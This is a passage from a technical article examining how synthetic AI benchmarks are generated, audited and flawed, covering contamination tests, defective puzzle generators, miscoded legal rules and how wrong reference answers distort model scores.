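In Cheng and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5 writes all three parts from the original question and answer. Programs then check that the code runs, that the sampler produces valid values, and that the verifier returns the original answer for the original values (3 for n = 5 and k = 2). If a check fails, the model receives an error report and tries again, up to 20 times. Once the parts pass, an ordinary computer can generate each new item in milliseconds, with no further model calls.

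The conversion worked on the first attempt for all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For Beyond-AIME, a set of 100 harder competition problems, it worked for 63 on the first attempt and 89 within 20 attempts. For the other 11, the pipeline uses the original question with a new opening phrase, such as "Consider this AIME-style task".

Converting GSM8K cost roughly $100, or about 8 cents per question. Converting 270 problems from the AIME school competition cost about $3,000, or $11 each. The cost per item falls as each template produces more items, so 100 items from every AIME template would cost about 11 cents each.

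The check against the original answer tests the verifier on only one set of numbers. A verifier for the apples problem that returned k + 1 would pass, because 2 + 1 = 3, but for n = 9 and k = 2 it would return 3 instead of 7. GPT-5 is unlikely to make that mistake with apples, but it could write a formula for a competition problem that happens to work only for the original numbers. VarBench, which builds templates in much the same way, had wrong answers for about one in twenty of its GSM8K items.

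Cheng and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that VeRA's GSM8K questions are sound. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed 28 of the original questions but only 10 of the rewritten ones. If faulty questions cause many of these shared failures, the rewritten set has fewer faults. But the rewritten questions could also be easier, and GPT-5's answers may match errors in an answer key that it helped to write.

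VeRA can also make a problem harder by changing what it asks. In a harder version of the apples problem, Alice then buys m more apples, so the verifier returns n − k + m. The original answer is no longer a useful check, so a language model judges the verifier's new answer. In five separate trials, the model sees that answer twice and a deliberately wrong answer three times, and must judge at least four of the five correctly.

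To set that threshold, doctoral students checked 50 AIME variants by hand. When the judge had to mark an answer correct at least four times out of five, one wrong answer passed and three correct ones were rejected. Requiring all five would have stopped the wrong answer but rejected 14 correct ones. One error in 50 is encouraging, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

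A harder version of a problem can also introduce an ambiguity. One AIME problem concerns a triangle with a corner A, where I is the centre of the circle that fits inside the triangle and O is the centre of the circle through its corners. The lines IA and IO meet at a right angle, and the task is to find the product of the two sides that meet at A. A harder version changes the right angle to 60°, gives the circles radii of 5 and 15, and has a stored answer of 600. But two lines that cross at 60° also form an angle of 120°, and if that is the angle between the directions from I to A and from I to O, the answer is 375. The paper's condensed wording does not specify which angle it means. The original was unambiguous because both angles were 90°.

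### Do lower scores on rewritten questions show memorisation?

Models may see benchmark questions and answers during training, a problem known as contamination. A model that has memorised an answer should do worse when the numbers change. Cheng and colleagues used this idea to compare two years of the AIME. They took the 30 problems from each year, made two rewritten versions of each, and gave 16 models five attempts at every question.

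| Model | Change, 2024 | Change, 2025 | 2024, original | 2024, rewritten | 2025, original | 2025, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-high | −16.7 | −0.3 | 92.0% | 75.3% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-thinking | −13.0 | −2.3 | 92.0% | 79.0% | 90.0% | 87.7% |
| Minimax-M2 | −29.0 | −19.7 | 84.7% | 55.7% | 76.7% | 57.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5-thinking | −10.0 | −10.0 | 84.0% | 74.0% | 78.7% | 68.7% |
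| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | −2.7 | −9.0 | 48.7% | 46.0% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Average of all 16 | −14.2 | −7.1 | 84.5% | 70.2% | 79.2% | 72.1% |

(Changes are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.)

Every model scored lower on the rewritten problems in both years, and 14 of the 16 dropped further on the older set, from 2024. Cheng and colleagues argue that because the same pipeline rewrote both sets, the difference is hard to explain unless the models had more prior exposure to the 2024 exam.

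However, the same pipeline can make one problem much harder and leave another unchanged. In one 2024 problem, the corners of a regular octagon are coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. Every colouring with up to three blue corners works and none with more than four does, so only those with exactly four need careful counting. The rewritten version uses a 12-sided polygon, for which colourings with four, five or six blue corners all need careful counting. Gemini 3 Pro solved the original but failed the new version. Cheng and colleagues present this as a sign that the model had memorised a pattern, but the new problem also takes considerably more work.

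Wrong reference answers would lower scores too. Each original problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so five templates that produced wrong answers or much harder questions could explain GPT-5.1-high's entire loss on the 2024 set. The results for the other models are consistent with this. Twelve of the 16 lost between 11 and 17 points on the 2024 problems, and a few bad or difficult templates would affect most models similarly. Memorisation could also produce similar losses if the developers all trained on the same websites.

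On two other benchmarks, rewriting hardly changed the average score. It went from 79.3% to 79.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, and from 58.3% to 57.3% on Beyond-AIME. Rewriting therefore does not always make questions harder, but neither benchmark is closely comparable to AIME 2024. The pipeline kept a rewritten GPQA question only if a model usually gave the expected answer, which favours easier questions. The Beyond-AIME set probably includes the 11 original problems with new opening phrases.

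Memorisation may well explain part of the difference between the two years, but this experiment doesn't measure how much. It would help if people solved the 60 rewritten 2024 problems and compared their difficulty with that of the originals. Another test would use a model whose training data ended before the 2024 exam. If it solved most of the originals but still lost about 14 points on the rewritten versions, memorisation could not explain the drop.

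### A simulated company with a hidden log

The answer to a VeRA question depends only on the few values in its template, but answers to questions about a company's data often depend on the data's history, such as which table replaced another or when an accounting rule changed. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google platform that creates this history along with the data.

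One of their examples is a coffee shop over 14 days. On day 3, the shop starts recording which milk each customer chooses. This single event freezes a copy of the old sales table, adds a milk column to the current table, and produces a memo about the new menu. The new column is blank for the first two days' sales. On day 10, the shop starts giving its staff free drinks, which appear in the sales table at $0, and another memo explains the policy.

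Suppose an agent has to count the oat-milk drinks the shop sold, using the current table and leaving out the free staff drinks. The agent can read the tables and memos but not the simulation log, which records the event behind each change, when it happened and which rule applied. The log serves much the same purpose as the source record in MM-OptBench, except that it describes a sequence of changes rather than a single state.

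SynthCorp builds such a company in four stages. First, a language model proposes types of event from a short description of the business, and a person can review and edit them. The model then translates each type into a program made from 12 permitted operations, such as creating a table, adding rows or writing a document. Next, a scheduler places the events on a calendar, and running them in order produces the data and the log. Finally, language models write questions and reference programs, using the log to work out which tables and rules apply.

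Zhang and colleagues generated seven companies with 256 questions. The smallest coffee business has 33 tables and 11 documents, and the largest has about 1,400 of each. Answering the questions takes more than knowing how the tables are structured. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 54.6% correctly when given only that structure, and 88.8% when it could explore the data and documents.

A table and a document generated from the same event can still disagree, because a language model writes the document. Another model, acting as a judge, flagged 3.6% of operations in the six smaller companies and 7.1% in the largest because their output contradicted their instructions or data. Most were documents whose figures, status codes or column descriptions did not match the database. Zhang and colleagues argue that the reference answers are unaffected, because the reference programs run on the finished database.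 The answers do match the data, but an agent that relied on a wrong code in a memo could still lose marks for following the company's own instructions.

The simulated data also have some odd patterns. In the largest coffee business, from day 8 onwards, 82% to 100% of each day's receipts are timestamped 6 a.m. This does not matter for a question about finding the right table, but it would make a question about the busiest hour rather pointless, even though the reference program would compute the answer correctly.

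### Auditing the reference programs

Each reference program is a database query whose result is the stored answer. Several language models write queries for the same question and debate any differences, using the log as evidence. A separate audit then applies four tests.

| Test | A mistake it could catch in the coffee shop |
|---|---|
| The answer agrees with the logged history of changes | Treating the blank milk entries from days 1 and 2 as real choices |
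| The program reads only authoritative tables | Taking sales from the frozen copy |
| The filters and calculations match the rules that generated the data | Counting free staff drinks as sales |
| Adding rows to a frozen copy leaves the answer unchanged | Adding the frozen copy's sales to those in the current table |

For the last test, suppose the shop makes 200 sales on the first two days and 1,200 afterwards. The current table has all 1,400, while the frozen copy repeats the first 200. A faulty program that adds the two tables returns 1,600. The audit makes a scratch version of the database, inserts 10 invented rows into the frozen copy and runs the program again. The faulty program now returns 1,610, so the audit rejects it. A correct program still returns 1,400.

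Passing shows only that those extra rows did not affect the result. A program that wrongly counted free staff drinks would still pass, because that mistake is unrelated to the frozen copy.

SynthCorp discards any question that fails a test, and keeps and labels the rest. "Log-verified" means that at least one test directly confirmed the answer. "Corroborated" means that only a hint supports it. These hints come with the event descriptions and explain how to query the affected data correctly, but they are not independent evidence because SynthCorp also uses them to write questions. "Unverified" means that no test could confirm or reject the answer. It may well be correct, but its only support comes from the models that wrote and debated the program.

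The log helped correct the answer to a question about the largest coffee business. Part of the answer is the number of customers who were Bronze members of the loyalty scheme on 21 August. On 26 August, the company changed some customers' membership levels and overwrote the old ones. The first reference program used the current table and counted 880 Bronze members. During the debate, the models found the later change in the log and switched to a table of past memberships, which gives the correct figure of 826.

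Claude Opus 5.5 answered 880 in all 12 of its attempts, a mistake that would have matched the reference if the first program had remained in place. The Bronze example shows that agreement between agents and reference answers is weak evidence that the references are correct, because an agent and whoever wrote the reference program can overlook the same thing. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite such agreement as confirmation, reporting that leading agents matched the references on 90% to 94% of runs after allowing for differences in format.

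### Questions that follow from a specification

Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AvalancheBench*, also hide the history behind a company's data, but they derive the answers differently. They first specify a simulated world, including its customers, products and events. Programs and language models then turn the specification into tables, customer reviews, images and documents. The benchmark has 58 questions about a clothing shop, a travel agency and a software company's support department.

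Before accepting a question, Kłeczek and colleagues check that the specification alone gives exactly one answer. For example, the clothing shop's reviews do not state which type of customer wrote them, but the generator recorded the customer type, product and rating behind each review. The team can find which type of customer likes a product most by grouping those records and comparing the average ratings.

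This check would catch a question that depends on something the simulation never defined, but it does not show that an agent can find the answer in the visible data. Half of the reviews are short, generic comments such as "works as expected", which reveal neither the product nor the type of customer. Experts therefore examine samples of the generated text and images to confirm that the informative ones contain the intended clues. The team also checks that text-recognition software can read facts that appear only in pictures inside the support documents.

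SynthCorp takes its answers from the finished data, so chance patterns in the data affect the answers. AvalancheBench takes them from the specification, which can differ from the data. In the travel agency's world, for example, a polished style has no direct effect on how often people click on an advertisement. Polished advertisements are still clicked more often in the data, partly because the agency uses them more for popular subjects such as festivals. Comparing advertisements with the same subject reduces the gap from 8.35% to 3.88%. The reference answer is that the gap shrinks, which is true of the data and fits the specification. If the question had been how much a polished style increases clicks, the answer from the specification would have been zero, while a careful analysis of the data could have given 3.88%.

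Marking can still be inexact when the specification is precise. Agents answer AvalancheBench's questions in written reports, which three language models grade against the reference. All three agreed on 67% of the answers, and Kłeczek and colleagues have not yet compared the models' grades with human markers' grades.

### Comparing construction costs

| Benchmark | Reported cost | Result | Work not included |
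|---|---|---|---|
| MM-OptBench | 800–900 person-hours and 0.6 processor-hours of solving | 780 items in 26 subcategories | Running the tested models |
| VeRA, GSM8K | About $100 | Templates for 1,319 questions | Writing the original questions |
| VeRA, AIME | About $3,000 | Templates for 270 problems | Writing the original problems |
| SynthCorp, smallest coffee business | 27 minutes and 96 model calls | 33 tables and 11 documents | Human review of the events, and writing and auditing 37 questions |
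| SynthCorp, largest coffee business | Nearly 12 hours and about 2,900 model calls | About 1,400 tables and 1,400 documents | Human review of the events, and writing and auditing 62 questions |

The $11 for an AIME template and the more than 30 hours for each MM-OptBench subcategory cover different work. VeRA starts from problems that people have already written and tested, while MM-OptBench's total also includes pictures and extensive human review. People checked only 50 of VeRA's AIME variants, so VeRA's saving comes partly from automation and partly from less checking.

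A benchmark can be expensive to run even if it was cheap to build. One run of AvalancheBench's three tasks costs $47 on average, mostly because the agents use language models to analyse the reviews, images and documents.

### Training on the generator

No model could have memorised the answer to a newly generated item. But a developer who has the generator can train a model on thousands of similar items, and the model may then do well on new items without improving much at anything else.

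Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *ArgGYM*, which generates problems about rules and arguments in which new evidence can overturn a conclusion. In some tasks, a model must analyse which conclusions stand. In others, it must change the rules so that a particular conclusion stands or falls, and a program checks whether the change works.

The team built a fixed benchmark of 1,440 items for comparing models and used different random seeds to generate separate training items. It set aside another 1,440 items to test the trained model, because it had used the untrained model's scores on the fixed benchmark to choose which kinds of problem to train on. That choice meant the benchmark was not fully independent of the training, even though none of its items were in the training data.

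The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, by rewarding it for correct answers.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Second test set, all tasks | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Tasks that change the rules | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| Tasks that analyse the arguments | 16.4% | 26.6% |
| Difficulty levels absent from training | 6.2% | 38.4% |
| Fixed benchmark | 20.8% | 52.7% |

The model had not seen any of the test items, so it must have learned something that works across the generator's problems. Part of this is a real skill, since the model also improved on levels more complex than those in its training. But the skill carried over little to 13 other benchmarks, where the changes ranged from −0.8 to +5.4 points. The largest gain, on GPQA Diamond, came mostly from finishing answers within the length limit more often. Among answers that both versions of the model completed,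 the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. A few related benchmarks had little room for improvement, because the untrained model already scored above 92% on them. Even so, it would be misleading to read the rise from 20% to 53% as a general improvement in reasoning.

The last row of the table shows that, after training, the model scored almost the same on the fixed benchmark as on the second test set, so comparing the two scores would not have revealed that it had trained on the generator. VeRA's test for contamination has the same weakness. If a developer trains a model on rewritten AIME problems, the model may do as well on further rewrites as on the originals, in which case the test would not detect the training.

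Cheng and colleagues recommend using separate templates for training and evaluation, and keeping the evaluation templates and random seeds private. Keeping only the seeds private would hide the individual items but still reveal the patterns they share. Private templates also give only partial protection if they resemble the public ones. In Deveci and colleagues' experiment, training raised the model's score by 29.6 points on combinations of task and difficulty that the training had not included.

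### Many items from few templates

If a model can solve one apples problem, it can probably solve the next one from the same template. A thousand of these problems would measure very precisely how well it subtracts, but provide little evidence about anything else.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much such similarity matters. Suppose a benchmark has N items, with m from each template. Let ρ be the correlation between a model's results on two items from the same template. It is 0 if success on one tells nothing about the other, and 1 if the model always solves either all of a template's items or none. The benchmark then provides about as much information as

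N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items.

MM-OptBench has 780 items, 30 in each of 26 subcategories. If we treat each subcategory as one template and assume, for illustration, that ρ is 0.3, the formula gives 780 / (1 + 29 × 0.3), or about 80 independent items. For a model that solves half the items, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points instead of 3.5. This wider margin applies only to conclusions about optimisation problems in general. For claims about these 26 subcategories alone, having 30 items from each is an advantage. Li and colleagues list overuse of a single structural template among the benchmark's remaining risks.

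VeRA makes this easy to overlook because generating extra items takes almost no effort. Cheng and colleagues suggest drawing at least five sets of variants and reporting how much a model's score varies between them. This measures the effect of the sampled names and numbers, and the variation will shrink as the sets get larger. Because all the sets come from the same 30 original problems, it doesn't measure how the score would change with 30 different ones. To estimate that, researchers would have to resample whole templates, keeping all the items from each one together.

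Questions can also depend on one another without sharing a template. AvalancheBench presents all the questions about a business together, and agents often reuse the result of one question in another. Kłeczek and colleagues found that failures caused by this reuse accounted for 29% of lost marks. For example, an agent that misidentifies the subjects of the travel advertisements can lose marks on several questions for one mistake.

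The most useful way to enlarge such a benchmark is therefore to add new kinds of problem. Once an AIME template has produced a few dozen items, an $11 template for a different problem will probably add more evidence than another thousand items from the old one, even though those are nearly free.

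## Errors that a shared source does not prevent

Every new kind of problem needs a new renderer and a new solver, and either can introduce mistakes. Even with a single source record, the two can use different values, which is drift inside the generator. In a shared error, they use the same values, but the record contains something false or the solver follows a wrong rule. Comparing the files can expose drift, but finding a shared error usually requires information from outside the generator, such as the rules of a puzzle or the text of a law. Both problems can also occur together. When a solver leaves out a rule, as the flow solver did when it ignored capacities, its answer disagrees with the prompt, but every hidden file that relies on the same solver repeats the mistake.

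### Defects in two public collections

Reasoning Gym and SynLogic are public collections of problem generators for logic, mathematics and games. Reasoning Gym, introduced by Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), includes a scorer for each generator so that models can be trained by rewarding correct answers. In August 2026, Sileo and colleagues reported an audit of both collections that combined language models with human review. They found serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 generators and in nine of SynLogic's, counting only defects that appear with the default settings.

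Sileo and colleagues are not neutral judges, because they built a rival collection, Reasoning Core, which the same paper reports gives better training results on several tests. They acknowledge that the audit was neither independent nor blinded, and that they had repeatedly corrected their own generators beforehand. Their early reviews of Reasoning Core also found errors, including differences between ordinary mathematical notation and Python arithmetic. The error counts therefore don't show which collection is the most reliable. Their reports of individual defects are easier to trust, because they explain each defect and link to the code.

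In one SynLogic generator, the record contradicts itself. Futoshiki is a puzzle in which each number appears once in every row and column, and signs between some neighbouring squares show which number is larger. The generator fills in a valid grid, then draws each sign at random without looking at the numbers on either side. Two neighbouring numbers are never equal, so each sign has a one in two chance of being right. A default puzzle has four signs, and the chance that all four agree with the stored grid is

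(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 = 6.25%.

In the other 15 out of 16 puzzles, the stored solution breaks at least one of the signs shown to the model. Some of these puzzles may have a different solution, and others may have none, like the River Crossing puzzles with six pairs and a three-seat boat.

Reasoning Gym's generator for problems about the board game Go changes the record after choosing the answer. It sets up a move that captures stones, adds another stone at random, and checks only that the move is still legal. The extra stone may prevent the capture, but the move remains the reference answer. MM-OptBench avoids this mistake by finishing the record before it runs the solver.

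In some of Reasoning Gym's calendar questions, the error occurs later, when the renderer writes the prompt. These questions ask for the number of working days in a period that may run into the following year. The solver uses the correct dates, but the renderer prints the starting year for both dates. Suppose a period runs from Thursday 29 December 2022 to Wednesday 4 January 2023, which includes five weekdays. The prompt would give the end date as 4 January 2022, almost a year before the start, while the reference answer would still be 5. Only periods that cross the New Year have this fault, so a reviewer who sampled a few questions could easily miss it.

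A renderer can also leave out values that the solver uses. One SynLogic generator describes a collection of objects and then exchanges some of them for others. The prompt gives the size and material of the new objects, but not the names, origins, smells and colours that the generator also assigns them. The question may then be about one of these missing properties. For example, if it is about the colour of a new object, the correct answer is that the colour cannot be determined, but the reference answer is the colour the generator chose.

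SynLogic's minesweeper solver uses the right values but too few rules of deduction. In minesweeper, each visible number is the count of mines in the squares around it, and the prompt asks for every hidden square that must contain a mine. The solver's only rule is that if the number of mines still to find around a square equals the number of unknown squares there, all those unknown squares are mines.

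Suppose a board is three squares wide, with hidden squares a, b and c along the top and the numbers 1, 2 and 1 directly below them. If 1 stands for a mine and 0 for no mine, the numbers mean

a + b = 1, a + b + c = 2 and b + c = 1.

Subtracting a + b = 1 from a + b + c = 2 gives c = 1, so b = 0 and a = 1. The solver misses both mines because each number is smaller than the count of hidden squares it touches. If the solver finds at least one mine elsewhere on the board, the generator accepts the puzzle and stores the incomplete list. If a model then correctly lists every mine, its answer won't match the reference.

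Two of Reasoning Gym's defects are in how it checks answers. One affects questions about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes by fixed rules, where each answer is "True" or "False". The scorer converts the model's answer and the reference answer from text to true-or-false values, then compares them. Python converts any non-empty text to true, even the word "False", so the two values match whatever the model writes. An answer of "banana" earns full credit and would be rewarded during training.

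The other defect affects integration problems, in which the task is to find a function whose derivative is a given function f(x). The generator sometimes creates symbols named "sin" and "cos" that the algebra software SymPy does not recognise as the usual functions. SymPy may then leave the integral unsolved and return ∫ f(x) dx, which restates the question, as the stored answer. The checking program differentiates the stored answer and compares the result with f(x). This check is sound for a real solution, but it also accepts any unsolved integral, because differentiating ∫ f(x) dx always gives f(x).

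Here are six more of the defects, each with a simple illustration:

| Task | Defect | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of negative numbers (Reasoning Gym) | The prompt omits the brackets around the negative number | −2² is −4 by convention, but the stored answer is (−2)² = 4 |
| Counting rectangles (Reasoning Gym) | The reference counts the rectangles the generator drew, not the ones that are visible | Two rectangles that overlap at a corner form a third, but the stored answer is 2 |
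| Angles of a polygon (Reasoning Gym) | The prompt calls the shape convex, but the generator does not check this | Angles of 50°, 60° and 40° leave 210° for the fourth, which is impossible in a convex shape |
| Syllogisms (Reasoning Gym) | The solver omits one of the rules for a valid argument | "All cats are animals, all dogs are animals, so all cats are dogs" counts as valid |
| Arithmetic with powers (SynLogic) | The solver works through repeated powers from the left | 2 to the power 3 to the power 2 is 2⁹ = 512 by convention, but the solver gets 8² = 64 |
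| True-or-false statements (SynLogic) | The record contains a false fact | "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" counts as true |

The number of faulty generators is a poor guide to the number of faulty items, because the futoshiki defect spoils nearly every puzzle and the calendar defect only a few. The count of 13 faulty generators is also too low for anyone using Reasoning Gym as a benchmark, because six more store one answer where others may be valid, and their scorers reject the alternatives. Sileo and colleagues exclude these six because a more flexible scorer could accept other valid answers. Including them brings the total to 19 of 105 generators.

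### Policies translated into code

Puzzles have short, settled rules. Laws and official forms are longer, and a programmer who translates them into code can leave something out or apply a rule the wrong number of times.

RuleArena Tax, the benchmark with the missing zero rule, is a simple case. Let t be the tax before credits, c the credits, o other taxes and p the payments already made. The form and the program that wrote the answer key calculate the final amount differently:

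form: max(0, t − c) + o − p

program: (t − c) + o − p

The results differ only when the credits exceed the tax, which happens in 27 of the 300 cases (3 at the lowest level of complexity, 11 at the middle level and 13 at the highest). One missing operation causes all 27 wrong references.

Other reference answers may still be unsound after the rule is restored. For one taxpayer with a business loss of $1,706, a natural reading of the form gives a self-employment tax of −1,706 × 0.153, or about −$261. The program returns zero because it applies a minimum-earnings threshold that the prompt does not fully explain. Xiao and Cai found that the program relies on this threshold in 21 cases, and that in all 300 cases it enters zero for a form that is not available. They kept both assumptions, so their answer key corrects only the zero rule.

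*OpenExempt* (2026) presents a framework that generates bankruptcy problems from structured legal knowledge. In bankruptcy, people can protect some of their property from creditors, up to a limit for each kind. One record includes a car worth $8,200 and an exemption that protects $4,450 per claim. The hidden annotations allow two claims, for a combined limit of $8,900. One program, meant to find the most the exemption can protect, applies it once and returns $4,450. Another program, which works out the best overall plan, applies it twice and protects the full $8,200, which is more than the supposed maximum.

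Xiao and Cai found conflicts like this in 33 of 100 records. When they reran the program that computes the maximum, it reproduced the published amounts exactly, including the conflicting ones. The conflict alone does not show which amount is legally correct. But a deliberate rule of one claim per couple seems unlikely, because another record protects $930 of a couple's jacket, which exceeds one person's $500 clothing allowance, but only $15,000 of their $48,900 car, which is one person's vehicle allowance.

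Testing the code only on single people would not have revealed the mistake. Xiao and Cai tried making a second claim on 213 combinations of property and exemption. The second claim protected more in 98 of the 148 cases for married couples, but in none of the 65 for single people.

OpenExempt also gives these amounts to models as solved steps in later tasks, so an error in a hidden answer can also appear in the input that models see. Xiao and Cai used 69 records to measure the effect on a simplified task, in which models had to find the smallest total value that must remain unprotected. Each model answered once with the published amounts, once with corrected amounts and once with none.

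| Model | Published amounts | Corrected amounts | No amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 of 69 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 of 69 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 of 69 | 64 | 69 |

All three models did best without help from the benchmark. The published amounts clearly misled Haiku 5.5. Of its 19 wrong answers with those amounts, 16 were in cases where treating them as limits would change the result. The differences for the other two models are small enough to be due to chance.

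A reference program can also reach the right answer through errors that cancel out. *DeonticBench* (2026) has 6,232 tasks about applying legal rules, with reference programs in Prolog, a language for logical rules. In one tax case, Alice lives with her father Bob, who has no income and counts as her dependent. The law allows $2,000 for the taxpayer and $2,000 for each dependent, so Alice's allowance is $4,000. The program omits the $2,000 for Alice but counts Bob twice, because it finds two proofs that he is a dependent. The total is still $4,000, and the scorer accepts the resulting tax of $25,055.08. Fixing only the double counting would lower the allowance to $2,000 and raise the tax to $25,675.08, which is wrong.

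In another case, the program has to determine whether a couple with a taxable income of $42,876 owes $7,208 in tax. It correctly returns yes. But it leaves out the lower income limits of some tax brackets, so it can also derive $5,820 and $964 for the same couple. The test misses this error because it checks only whether $7,208 is among the amounts the program can derive.

Xiao and Cai found discrepancies in 20 of the 618 DeonticBench programs they screened, though the scoring rule accepts the output of all 618. They found 13 of these by comparing the code with the policy or by changing the inputs, not from a fault in the published case. None of the 20 shows that a stored answer is wrong. The errors matter more if someone trains a model on the programs or uses them to compute reference answers for new cases. For example, Alice's program would allow a taxpayer with no dependents nothing instead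 of $2,000.

### Why a faulty benchmark can pass its own tests

Suppose a benchmark generates a prompt x = T(r) and a reference answer y = V(r) from the same record r. The usual self-test either computes V(r) again and compares the result with y, or submits y to the scorer as if it were a model's answer. Neither test uses the prompt. If V omits a rule, computing V(r) again omits the same rule, which is why rerunning OpenExempt's code reproduced the conflicting amounts.

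Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, reports a perfect result on such a test. The benchmark has 100 questions about a fictional group of car dealers. A central file defines, for example, which repair jobs count towards service revenue and which dealers each user may see. A program generated the reference queries for most of the questions from this file, and the scorer uses the same file to check for violations. When Pillai submitted the reference queries to the scorer, they all ran, returned the expected results and triggered no violations.

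This is evidence that the scorer accepts its own references. But if the file defined service revenue wrongly, the reference queries and the scorer would both use that definition, and the result would still be 100%.

The self-test also missed that three questions did not state a year. The reference queries used 2025, while the system that Pillai was testing, also called GROUND, reasonably used the current year to date and got different figures. The self-test compared a query for 2025 with an answer for 2025, so it could not detect that the year was missing from the question. Pillai has since added the year to all three.

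These omissions lowered the system's score. It correctly answered 95.1% of the 82 questions that needed a query and missed four. Three of those were the questions without a year. In the fourth, the numbers were right but the table had a different layout.

Pillai also wrote 40 reference queries by hand for a real database of vehicle-safety complaints, and the system matched all 40. This is better evidence than the self-test because a mistake in the definitions is less likely to appear in queries that someone wrote separately, but it does not check the references for the original 100 questions. The scorer's count of violations is also not fully independent. The GROUND system runs the same checks on its own queries and revises any that fail, so both the system and the scorer would miss a violation that those checks cannot detect.

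Reasoning Core's generators run slightly broader self-tests, which confirm that each stored reference answer earns full credit and that answers to unrelated items do not always earn it. A check like the second should expose the Game of Life scorer, which accepts anything. Neither check would expose the wrong year in the calendar questions or the missing mines, because in both cases the scorer works as intended but the item is faulty. Sileo and colleagues describe the checks as basic tests of whether the generator and scorer work together, not of whether the answers are right.

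### The risks that remain in MM-OptBench

MM-OptBench has more safeguards than any of these benchmarks, but Li and colleagues list six kinds of problem that could still get through:

- problems that are impossible or trivial but pass the early checks
- solvers with unstable running times
- outdated files, or files that disagree with one another
- mismatches between the picture and the text
- solutions that a prompt or picture gives away
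- too little variety within a family of problems

The list includes drift, because someone can still edit a renderer so that it no longer prints the values the solver uses. The main part of the paper says that deriving everything from one record "prevents" drift, but an appendix says, more accurately, that it "reduces" drift.

The list has no separate entry for a solver that consistently solves the wrong problem. The checks on each solution can catch this error, but a wrong solution would pass if the same person misread a rule when writing both the solver and the check.

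A correct item can also be a poor test, for example if its best solution is almost forced. A solver would still certify it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot prove that every picture or choice of numbers is the best one.

### How wrong references change scores

Suppose a share e of a benchmark's references is wrong, and a model's true accuracy is a. If the model is equally accurate on all the items, and its answers never happen to match a wrong reference, its measured accuracy is

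a(1 − e).

In RuleArena Tax, the missing zero rule affects 27 of 300 references, so the error rate e is 9%. A model that is right 95% of the time would score 0.95 × 0.91 ≈ 86.5%. A perfect model would score 91%, and its developers might waste time looking for a weakness it does not have.

Models sometimes match a wrong reference answer, usually by making the same mistake. If they do so on a share m of the faulty items, measured accuracy rises to a(1 − e) + me. For example, a model that ignored the zero rule in RuleArena Tax could earn marks for that mistake.

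When faults affect all models equally, they lower the scores and shrink the gaps but do not change the order. With e = 9%, models with true accuracies of 95% and 85% would score 86.5% and 77.4%. But a mistake in a generator usually affects one kind of problem, and models have different strengths. Take a benchmark with ten templates of equal size, one of which has a wrong reference for every item:

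| | Accuracy on the nine sound templates | Accuracy on the faulty template | True score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 100% | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Model B | 84% | 50% | 80.6% | 75.6% |

Model A is better overall but scores lower, because the benchmark gives it no credit for the problems it is best at. Generating more items would reduce the random error in both scores, which would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

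RuleArena Tax shows the same effect in a milder form. Xiao and Cai scored the same responses twice, once with the original references and once with the zero rule restored. Their totals let us separate the 27 affected cases from the other 273.

| Model | Correct on 273 unaffected cases | Correct on 27 affected cases | Original score (of 300) | Corrected score (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT6 Luna | 241 (88%) | 20 (74%) | 241 | 261 |
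| Haiku 5.5 | 208 (76%) | 16 (59%) | 209 | 224 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 (71%) | 25 (93%) | 195 | 220 |

Gemma 4 31B did worst of the models on the unaffected cases but best on the affected ones, where it got no credit under the original references. Correcting the references cut Haiku's lead over Gemma from 14 cases to 4 but did not change the ranking. Haiku's original score also includes one answer that matched a wrong reference because other mistakes happened to cancel out.

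The simple formula still gives roughly the right totals. From the corrected scores, it predicts original scores of 79.2% for Luna, 67.9% for Haiku and 66.7% for Gemma, compared with actual scores of 80.3%, 69.7% and 65.0%. It overestimates Gemma's score because it assumes that Gemma did no better on the affected cases than on the rest.

Evidence from benchmarks with human-written labels is mixed on how much label errors affect results. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that models often misclassify. Accepting corrected labels alongside the originals raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on a sample of 598 images. The ranking of models changed much less. The original and corrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.90, so about 95% of model pairs kept the same order.

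The ranking changed much more in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026). The paper examines BIRD, a benchmark in which AI agents write database queries to answer questions posed in ordinary language. After researchers corrected part of the benchmark, the accuracy of 16 agents changed by between −7% and +31% relative to their original scores. On average, 16.4 of an agent's answers went from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. An overall error rate therefore isn't enough to predict how far a ranking will move, because it doesn't show which models the errors favour.

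A second test set may not reveal the problem either. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the items in BIRD's public development set have errors. When two systems have nearly equal scores on that set, the one ahead also leads on BIRD's hidden test set more often than chance would predict. Similar errors in both sets could produce this agreement by rewarding the same systems for matching them, which makes the agreement less reassuring than it would normally be. The hidden labels are not available to check, so this remains a suspicion. It is more certain that errors will recur when a generator produces the items, because a new random seed changes the numbers but not the faulty code. In a new set of futoshiki puzzles, the stored solution would again contradict the signs in about 94% of cases.

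## How generator errors are found and repaired

A check can expose a mistake in a generator only if the check does not repeat it. The easiest checks run automatically, but they rely on most of the same assumptions as the code they test. More independent checks need a second program or a person who knows the rules of the problem, which takes more work.

### Automatic tests

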